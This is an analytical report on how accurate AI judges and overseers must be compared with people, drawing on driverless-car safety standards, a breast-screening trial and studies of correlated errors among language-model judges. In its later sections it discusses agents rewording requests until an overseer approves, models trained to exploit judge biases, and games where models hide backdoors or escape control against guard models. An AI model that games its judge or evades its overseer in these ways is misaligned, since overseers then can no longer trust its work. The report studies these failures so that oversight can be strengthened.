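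Running 300 items 100 times each would not provide 30,000 independent trials, because a judge that catches a flaw once will probably catch it again. The items also have to resemble the ones the judge will see in use. A model can easily generate thousands of planted errors, but if they are all of a few familiar types, the bound applies only to errors of those types.

### People working with AI

In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to the emphasis on comparing AI with people. They argue that such comparisons encourage developers to build replacements for human workers, and that researchers should instead measure how much better people perform with AI than without it. They also cite evidence that the most accurate AI system is not always the best partner, because people may find its mistakes hard to predict.

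For judging tasks, the objection is strongest when a person makes the final decision. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of flaws, an AI judge misses 20%, and either can reject an item. These separate rates don't determine how many flaws they miss together. If their misses are independent, together they miss 6%. If the reviewer also misses every flaw the AI judge misses, or approves whatever it approves, together they miss 20%.

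The follow-up study in *Machine Bullshit* suggests that people may often defer to an AI judge. The researchers showed 300 participants the judge's verdicts and reasoning, and 89% to 96% of individual responses agreed with the judge, depending on the kind of bullshit. In the main study, people working without the judge had barely agreed with one another. The paper acknowledges that seeing the reasoning probably influenced participants. The reasoning may have helped them notice real problems, or they may have approved whatever sounded reasonable. Including some deliberately wrong verdicts would have shown which was more common.

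The objection is weaker when an AI overseer acts alone, as the classifier in Claude Code does, because its own miss rate then matters most. Kulveit and colleagues accept that systems such as self-driving cars need testing on their own, and that these tests answer a different question from tests of teams. When people supervise an AI system's decisions, they recommend measuring how many errors the supervisors detect and whether the supervisors can stay attentive.

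A company that plans to keep its human reviewers could test the reviewers alone, the AI judge alone, and the two together on the same flawed and sound items. In the combined test, half of the reviewers could record their own verdict before seeing the AI judge's, which would show how often they abandon a correct judgment.

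## Safety standards based on human performance in driving and medicine

Driverless taxis and breast-screening software already do work that only people used to do. Governments and medical researchers have therefore had to decide how well a machine must perform compared with people, and which people to compare it with.

### Legal standards for driverless cars

According to a summary by iMOVE, a transport research center, a German government commission found in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do. The commission called this a "positive balance of risk". The test compares totals, so a car could pass even if it caused some crashes that no person would have caused. It also does not specify how much safer the car has to be.

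Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding comparison group. Its section on the *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make such vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make the roads safer overall, which is close to the German test.

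The government published draft principles in June 2026 with a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation explains that careful and competent drivers are safer than average, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. Britain's law commissions had earlier considered two alternatives, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault and a driver who is safer than average. Everyone who responded to the commissions wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about whether the standard should be stricter than that.

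The Act allows a standard above that of careful and competent drivers, but the draft requires only that vehicles match them. The government's reasons are mostly practical. Nobody has defined a higher standard, a proposed United Nations regulation uses the same standard as the draft, and stricter rules could delay vehicles that would prevent crashes. Some respondents thought the standard too low for machines that never get tired. The trade association ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

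The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, local crash records are unreliable in some places, and crash figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road. Officials would instead check whether the vehicle behaves like a careful driver, for example by anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. This assumes that a car that drives like a careful person will crash as rarely as that person. The assumption is doubtful when the car has faults that people don't have, and the government expects automated vehicles to bring some new risks.

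Another of the draft principles is that vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, such as cyclists, even if total harm falls. A similar rule would catch an AI judge whose bias is smaller than people's but in the opposite direction.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles.

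| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

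Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. It gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. It also adjusted the injury rate for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It didn't adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those human rates are probably too low, which would understate Waymo's advantage.

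Counting the wrong unit could have reversed some of these results. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing the number of Waymo vehicles in crashes with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo instead counts vehicles for both itself and human drivers. The method comes from peer-reviewed research by Waymo's staff, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The crash reports are public, so outsiders can check the results.

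The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk ones, so it does not directly test the British standard. Waymo would like a crash rate for sober drivers, but calculating one requires good data on how many miles people drive sober, which nobody has. Even if careful and competent drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower than theirs.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so some of the rear-end crashes may have been people driving into a Waymo taxi.

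Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that proving a car's reliability on deaths and injuries could take hundreds of millions of miles, or even hundreds of billions. The rule of three gives a figure near the low end of that range. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and roughly 37,000 people die on the roads. To show that its death rate was below this average, a fleet would need to drive about 260 million miles without a death, or about 410 million with one death.

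### The case for early deployment

Self-driving cars that were even slightly safer than human drivers could save many lives if they came into use early. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, modeled 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

In the first scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They improve with experience, are about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait until the cars are nearly perfect, so sales start in 2040. These cars spread faster but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them.

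The two most important assumptions are that the cars need widespread use to improve quickly and that the public will tolerate their early crashes. Waymo's record casts some doubt on the first. According to the British consultation, Waymo had cut serious-injury crashes by 85% by January 2025, after 56.7 million driverless miles, or about 0.002% of what Americans drive in a year. If cars can become this safe in small fleets, waiting for very safe cars would take less time and lead to fewer deaths than in the second scenario.

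Kalra has doubts about the second assumption. A backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, so Kalra thinks the right time for deployment is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded a self-driving company, which it says had no influence on the research.)

### How safe the public wants the cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people would reject a self-driving car only slightly safer than a human driver. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. About half judged the risks of human-driven cars, and the rest judged those of self-driving cars. Participants read a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said how acceptable each was. For equal shares of the two groups to accept the risk, self-driving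 cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. The ratio for injuries was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

The survey answers are also a reason not to take such limits literally, because people in South Korea and China evidently travel by road despite risks they call unacceptable. Half of the South Korean participants would accept a yearly risk of death from human-driven cars of no more than about 1 in 100,000. The real risk was over eight times that limit in South Korea and about ninety times the equivalent limit in China.

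Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. In the first study, with 1,745 people, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. In the third study, with 1,925 people, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Most of the demand for above-average safety therefore applied to human drivers too.

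Shariff and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that people overrate their own driving and won't accept a car they believe drives worse than they do. In the second study, the typical participant claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans. The other is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person.

The third study tested the first explanation by telling half the participants that most people overrate themselves. This lowered their average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then demanded less of human drivers, but not reliably less of self-driving cars. Overconfidence may therefore explain little of what people demand from machines.

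### Whether the demand is reasonable

People can reasonably want a self-driving car to be safer than the average driver. A sober, attentive person who switches to a car that is 10% safer than average may face more risk than before, because drunk and distracted drivers raise the average risk. The British standard partly addresses this concern by leaving such drivers out of the comparison.

Demanding more from a machine than from an equally safe person is harder to justify. One possible justification is loss of control, since a driver can slow down in heavy rain and the passenger of a driverless car often cannot. But Shariff and colleagues compared self-driving cars with rides from a human driver, where the passenger isn't steering either and can at most ask the driver to be more careful.

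Distrust seems to matter more. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride in either a human-driven or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. The students accepted less risk from the self-driving car, and their lower trust in it explained this better than fear did. Some may not have believed the car was as safe as the researchers said, which would be a sensible doubt about a new technology.

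Liability could also matter, because victims may find it harder to hold anyone responsible for a machine's mistake. The British draft makes a regulated company responsible for keeping its vehicles up to standard. Shariff and colleagues did not tell participants who would be liable, so their results can't show whether telling them would have lowered the demand.

Shared faults are a better reason to demand a margin of safety. A faulty software update can affect every car in a fleet on the same day, while one person's bad driving habit endangers only the people nearby. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software, so a good average does not rule out a bad update.

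Other reactions look more like errors. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They accepted about twice the total risk to avoid being harmed by something meant to protect them. Public reactions to single crashes can be just as disproportionate, since one collision provides almost no evidence about a crash rate. After a Waymo taxi hit a motorbike in London in June 2026, many people online took it as proof that driverless cars are dangerous, as O'Malley (2026) describes on the blog *Odds and Ends of History*.

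These surveys support asking for more than average human safety, but they are a poor basis for choosing a specific number. The choice of number has also become less pressing for Waymo, because its rate of injury crashes is 5.6 times lower than the human benchmark, which is more than the injury ratio in either Asian survey.

### A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

Medical researchers can test a machine and its human baseline at the same time, on similar patients. The MASAI trial did this in Sweden's national breast-screening program, where two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

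Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

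The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The researchers chose a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the trial had to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI than without it.

| Measure | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening missed | 19.5% | 26.2% |
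| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed narrowly. Headlines such as AusDoc's reported a 12% reduction, but the interval also includes an 18% increase, so the trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. There is better evidence that screening itself improved. With AI, it missed a smaller share of cancers without raising more false alarms, and the difference in missed cancers was statistically significant.

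"No worse than radiologists" was a sensible standard because the software had another benefit. An earlier analysis found that it reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Lead author Jessie Gommers said in a *Lancet* news release, quoted by AJMC (2026), that this could free radiologists for other tasks and perhaps shorten waiting times. An interval cancer rate 20% above the standard one would mean about one more case for every 2,800 women. Whether the saved work justifies that risk is a value judgment.

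Measuring interval cancers also avoids a weakness of tests that compare an AI judge's verdicts with human ones. If the software and a radiologist both miss a tumor, they agree, but the tumor may still appear later as an interval cancer and count against them. However, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports using AI with radiologists but not replacing them.

### Why parity is harder to apply to text

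Crashes and cancers can be counted, and whether an airbag deployed doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the driving. Accepting a weak paper produces no comparable event, and even expert committees often disagree about which papers are weak, as they did at NeurIPS. An AI judge's errors are easier to count when the task has a clear failure, such as missing a planted mistake or approving a command that deletes files.

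Human performance is also well measured in driving and breast screening. Waymo could use police records covering billions of miles, and MASAI measured standard screening alongside the AI. Comparable human data rarely exist for text. The AAAI test with planted errors, for example, had no human baseline.

Counting errors gives a precise rate only if the cases are mostly independent. One woman's mammogram has no effect on another's, so a trial with 106,000 women provides a lot of information. Crashes are less independent, because the cars in a fleet share software. The problem can be worse for an AI judge if a few models write most of the texts it evaluates. These texts may share stylistic habits, so one weakness in the judge could affect thousands of verdicts. A test on 10,000 such texts may provide much less evidence than a test on 10,000 independent ones.

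The biggest difference is that writers can adapt to the judge. Authors want their papers accepted, and training rewards a model for whatever raises its score, as the overlong answers in the medical training experiment suggest. A miss rate measured on ordinary texts may therefore understate the rate for texts that people or models have tailored to the judge. Tumors do not adapt to the software used to detect them, and most road users do not try to make a driverless car crash, although one respondent to the British consultation warned that people might drive more aggressively around overly cautious cars.

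Approving coding agents' commands is more like driving and medicine than most judging of text is, because experimenters can insert plainly dangerous commands and count how many a person or an AI overseer stops, as Anthropic did. But an agent trained to get its commands approved could learn which explanations persuade the overseer, and a test with fixed commands would not measure how often those explanations work.

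## When an AI overseer must make fewer errors than people

An AI overseer's miss rate is only one part of the harm its mistakes do:

expected harm = items judged × share flawed × miss rate × harm per miss × chance that no later check catches it

An AI overseer at human parity has the same miss rate as people. The other four terms in the expected harm can still change. If they stay the same when the AI takes over from people, parity is enough to keep the expected harm the same. But the overseer may judge far more items, make the same errors as later checks, or face writers who have learned to please it. It may also check work that people could not judge well.

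### The case for parity

Suppose a company's reviewers miss 10% of flawed reports, and it replaces them with an AI judge that also misses 10% and rejects no more sound ones. If the reports are the same and a miss does the same harm, the expected harm per report doesn't change. The company saves money, and the reviewers can do other work. If the company insisted on a better judge, it would keep relying on reviewers who are no more accurate than the judge it turned down.

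An AI judge that is no better than people may still improve oversight if it works alongside them. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue in a forum post that people and AI judges have different strengths, so the two together should supervise AI systems better than either alone.

The same team tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI judge with a search engine correctly rated 87.7% of the sentences as accurate or inaccurate, while the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. The AI judge rated each sentence many times, and the researchers used the agreement between those ratings to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI judge was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human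 verdict for those sentences and the AI verdict for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people also saw the evidence that the AI judge had found, but not its verdict.

The researchers picked the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. Still, the weaker judge clearly helped. An AI judge that is only as good as people could help them in the same way, provided it catches flaws they miss.

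Later studies found it harder to get this benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. Combining human and AI verdicts by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the AI model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, which left little to gain from combining them.

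In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three people and Claude Sonnet on 3,957 safety-related items, such as plans that an AI agent should not carry out. The groups were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%. The researchers' methods for choosing between them did slightly worse, on average, than using the better of the two throughout.

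The argument for mixed panels therefore holds in principle, but the panels' benefit depends on knowing which member to trust on each item. Letting any member reject an item avoids this problem, but the panel then rejects more sound items.

### Volume

AI judges are cheap and fast, so developers who adopt them will often have them judge more items than people did. Suppose that 1% of items are flawed and the judge misses 10% of those. A human team that judges 200,000 items a year lets through 200 flawed ones. An AI judge with the same miss rate that judges 10 million items lets through 10,000. To keep the total at 200, it would need a miss rate of 0.2%, a fiftieth of the human rate.

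Whether the total matters depends partly on what would otherwise have happened to the extra 9.8 million items. If they already existed and nobody was checking them, all 98,000 flawed ones were getting through, and an AI judge at human parity would do a lot of good by stopping 88,200 of them. But if the items exist only because checking has become easier, for instance because a coding agent does more when it no longer waits for a person's approval, the extra misses are new harm.

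Even new harm may be acceptable, because the extra items usually bring extra benefits. Road safety statistics count crashes per mile because more driving causes more crashes but also gets more people where they want to go. The miss rate is likewise the right measure for an AI judge when each miss does limited, repairable damage.

The total is the better measure when misses add up or overwhelm the people who deal with them. A team that can repair 200 mistakes a year will not cope with 10,000, however good the rate looks. The total also matters when a single miss could do irreversible damage. Suppose that an AI overseer reviews 10 million commands a year and ten of them would be disastrous. With a miss rate of 10%, the chance that at least one gets through is

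1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or 65%.

To bring this below 1%, the miss rate has to be about 0.1%, regardless of how often people would have missed the same commands. Regulators of other dangerous technologies also set absolute limits. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites American rules that require aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour and nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

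A developer cannot usually reach such rates just by making the judge stricter. Suppose a judge misses 10% of flawed items and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.56. Moving its threshold until it misses only 0.2% of flawed items would make it reject about 62% of sound ones. To reach the lower miss rate without more false alarms, the judge would have to be much better at telling flawed items from sound ones, with a d′ of about 4.2. The developer would also have to show that the miss rate is that low, which takes about 1,500 flawed items without a miss.

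Another option is to add a second judge after the overseer. If it catches 90% of the flaws the overseer misses, the overseer in the first example can miss 2% instead of 0.2% and still keep the total at 200. Those flaws are likely to be the difficult ones, though, so a judge that catches 90% of flaws in general may catch fewer of them.

### Shared errors

Suppose three judges each miss 10% of flawed items, and any of them can reject an item. If their errors are independent, all three miss a flawed item with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

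Now suppose that their errors sometimes have a common cause, such as a gap in the training data that they all used. Let e be each judge's miss rate and r the share of flawed items on which this cause settles the outcome for all three at once. On those items, either all three judges miss the flaw, with probability e, or all three catch it. On the remaining share, 1 − r, the judges err independently, so all three miss with probability e³. Together,

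P = re + (1 − r)e³

With e = 0.10 and r = 0.5, P is 0.05 + 0.0005 = 0.0505, or 5.05%. The panel misses about 50 times as many flaws as a panel whose judges err independently, and about half as many as a single judge. Each judge still misses 10%, so a parity test that examines the judges one at a time cannot detect the panel's higher miss rate.

In this simple model, r is also the correlation between any two judges' errors, a quantity that several studies have measured or approximated.

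Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. With 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be due to wrong options that would tempt people too, but the study did not test people.

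Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Like Cohen's kappa, their measure corrects for chance, defined here as the agreement expected of two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that choose different wrong answers do not count as alike. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. The questions were all multiple-choice, so the result may not carry over to judges that write free-form assessments.

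Among more recent models, the more accurate judges also made more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right about 66% of the time, and the correlation was 0.20. If three judges each miss 8% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives a 4.5% chance that all three miss the same flaw, compared with 0.05% for independent judges.

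People share errors too, so the fair comparison is with a human panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had already labeled. The correlation between errors can be converted into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

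effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39, as on the main set of items, provide 2.2 effective votes. Kohli estimates that groups of ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of items, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16.

The comparison somewhat favors people, because the majority view of the same 100 people defined the correct answer. All nine models were "wrong" on 5.1% of the main items, and some of those items may have been ambiguous. But ambiguity cannot be the main explanation for their shared errors, because the nine models still provided only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

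Even if each AI judge misses no more flaws than each person, a panel of AI judges can miss more than a panel of people when the AI judges' errors are more correlated. If three people each miss 10% of flaws with a correlation of 0.1, all three miss 1.1%. Three AI judges with the same individual miss rate and a correlation of 0.4 would all miss 4.1%. At that correlation, each AI judge could miss only about 2.7% of flaws for the panel to match the human one.

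Studies differ on whether a panel of models beats its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges labeling products in online shops beat every one of its members, despite having only about 2.6 effective votes. One likely reason for the difference is that weak judges can outvote a strong one when accuracy varies a lot across the panel. A panel can be useful, but a developer should not treat the number of judges as a measure of safety.

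Adding a different kind of judge may help more than adding another similar model. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of people and models correlated at about 0.41, while those of the two main models correlated at 0.60. But a more varied panel can be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models and the five small open ones to their three strongest judges, the number of effective votes rose, but the majority verdict's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5%.

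An overseer can also share errors with the system it oversees, in which case it will mark wrong answers as correct. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Testing the overseer on flaws that people planted would not reveal this weakness, so a developer should also test it on mistakes that the overseen system actually made.

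### Selection

A small bias can become more important when somebody uses the judge's scores to choose between items. Suppose, as an illustration, that

score = quality + bias

Quality and bias are unrelated and normally distributed, with means of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, respectively. On a random item, the bias is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so it looks fairly harmless in an ordinary test.

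Now suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard deviation of the scores is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.80. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores, so on average it also accounts for 80% of the winning score, or about 2.24 points. The other 0.56 points come from bias.

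| Answers to choose from | Quality of the winner | Bias of the winner | Quality if the judge had no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |

Selection is still worthwhile in this example because quality rises along with bias. Training can do more damage because it changes what the writer produces, while selection only chooses from a fixed set. If the same effort can add one point of quality or three points of bias, training for the score will mostly add bias. This probably happened in the medical experiment, where almost all of a model's answers grew to the length limit under one judge.

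Repeated attempts have a similar effect on an overseer that only approves or rejects. Suppose that a flawed request has a 10% chance of approval and an agent can submit it in 20 different wordings. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In practice, the same overseer will often spot the same flaw again, so the probability should be lower, but it will be above the 10% that a single-attempt test would measure.

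Jain and colleagues warn that when people cannot judge reliably, training on their feedback may reward behavior that only looks good. Training with an AI judge that is as susceptible as people would therefore reward much of the same behavior. Matching the human level of bias offers no protection, because training can already exploit bias at that level.

The problem can also be worse with an AI judge than with people. A training run can consult the same judge millions of times, and it may have the same bias every time, whereas the biases of different people partly cancel out. If 25 raters in the example had unrelated biases and the developer averaged their scores, the standard deviation of the bias would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The score of the top-rated answer out of 100 would then include only about 0.02 points of bias. Averaging would not remove a bias that most people share.

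A judge can also favor models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% correct, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer who releases whichever model scores highest may therefore be selecting partly for resemblance to the judge. The correlation does not prove that the resemblance caused the higher marks.

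A panel of judges does not necessarily prevent this. Some developers train only on examples where several judges agree, but Hossain and colleagues point out that errors the judges share will pass this filter. When they trained small models on data with such errors, the models' preference for the better answers weakened once the errors affected about 20% of the data. Any change in how often the models preferred the better answer was too small to detect.

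An overseer that supplies training rewards should therefore meet the invariance standard for any cue that the writer can add at will, such as length, a confident tone or an invented citation. In practice, this means testing against a very small margin. The developer should also repeat the test after training, with a different judge or with people who check the substance, because the model may learn to use a cue that nobody tested. The standard can be looser for a cue outside the writer's control. For example, if the software attaches a truthful "written by AI" label to every item, a model under training cannot raise its score by changing the label.

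### The ability gap

A human miss rate is a useful standard only if people can do the task reasonably well. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people check answers in subjects they did not know. Each of 106 freelancers considered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

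GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants finished with 74% correct without a list and 73% with one, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. On average, their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Several said they concluded that GPT-4 was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes.

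An AI judge that approved everything would have scored 75% on this task. It would pass a test that required it to be as accurate as people, without catching any errors.

The participants could partly tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones, since their confidence moved less towards the wrong ones. Specialists would probably have done better, but they face the same difficulty once an AI system's work goes beyond what they can check.

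Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and co-workers, in which people who could chat with a model answered more questions correctly than people or the model did alone. On questions of fact, participants did best when they did not consult the model, and wrong answers were more common after longer conversations. The researchers suggest that participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. But harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that participants used this strategy.

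If people outperform a model only by correcting it on questions they already know the answers to, their success is little evidence that they could oversee stronger models. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of questions and defers to the model on the rest, and the model is right 75% of the time on both groups. Together they get 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75, or 82.5%, of the questions right, which is better than the model alone. Now suppose the model improves until it correctly answers every question the person knows. The person can no longer correct any of its errors, so the two together do exactly as well as the model alone.

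Help from an AI model can make people more likely to share its errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups of people without help were right on 36.7% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong. Groups that had seen up to three possible answers from the model, each with a short justification, were right on 20.6%. The study did not randomly assign people to receive help, so the help may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a baseline from people with AI assistance may already contain many of the model's errors.

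Engels and colleagues studied the gap between overseer and overseen by having models play games against each other. An attacker tries to get away with something, and a guard tries to stop it. In one game, the attacker hides a malicious function in a computer program. In another, based on the party game Mafia, it conceals its role from five other players. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess, where

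guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

The guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then worked out how these ratings rise with general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers.

They applied the results to a proposal for controlling very capable systems, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one, and so on. Every step must succeed, so if two steps each have a 70% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 49%. The table shows the estimated chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and the number of steps is chosen to maximize that chance.

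| Game | Guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The chances fall further when the gap is larger. They are not estimates of how well real oversight would work, because the games are simple and the results depend on the rules. In the code game, for instance, even the strongest attackers won only about half the time against the weakest guards, so the 10% presumably comes from extrapolating to attackers stronger than any in the experiment. Stronger attackers were also more likely to write backdoors that worked, but their backdoors were not harder to detect.

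The results vary widely, which suggests that task design matters as much as the size of the gap. Debate gave the best results, partly because stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

No people played these games, but the same reasoning applies to an AI overseer at the human level. Its ability would stay at that level while the systems it oversees improve, so it could meet the standard when the developer first tests it and become inadequate later.

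Human judgment remains part of the standard when the question is what people want. A commenter on the post by Bridgers and colleagues objected to treating human judgments as accurate by definition, because people's answers to hard questions vary with context and framing. Bridgers replied that human values are by definition the values people hold, although identifying them may require experts, careful deliberation and help from AI. If so, an AI judge of such questions should match people's considered views, and quick ratings from a paid survey would be a poor baseline.

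For factual questions that people cannot answer reliably, a developer needs another source of truth. The developer can test the overseer on planted flaws or, as Shi and colleagues suggest, have AI systems produce evidence, tests or smaller subtasks that people can check even when they could not have produced the answer themselves.

### Choosing a standard

When parity is not enough, a developer can decide how much harm is acceptable and rearrange the harm formula to find the miss rate it allows:

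miss rate = acceptable harm / (items judged × share flawed × harm per miss × chance that no later check catches it)

If the result is above the human miss rate, the overseer does not need to miss fewer flaws than people do under this formula. If it is below, the result becomes the highest miss rate the overseer is allowed. The share of flawed items is often uncertain, so the developer should calculate the result with several plausible values and use one that gives a strict standard.

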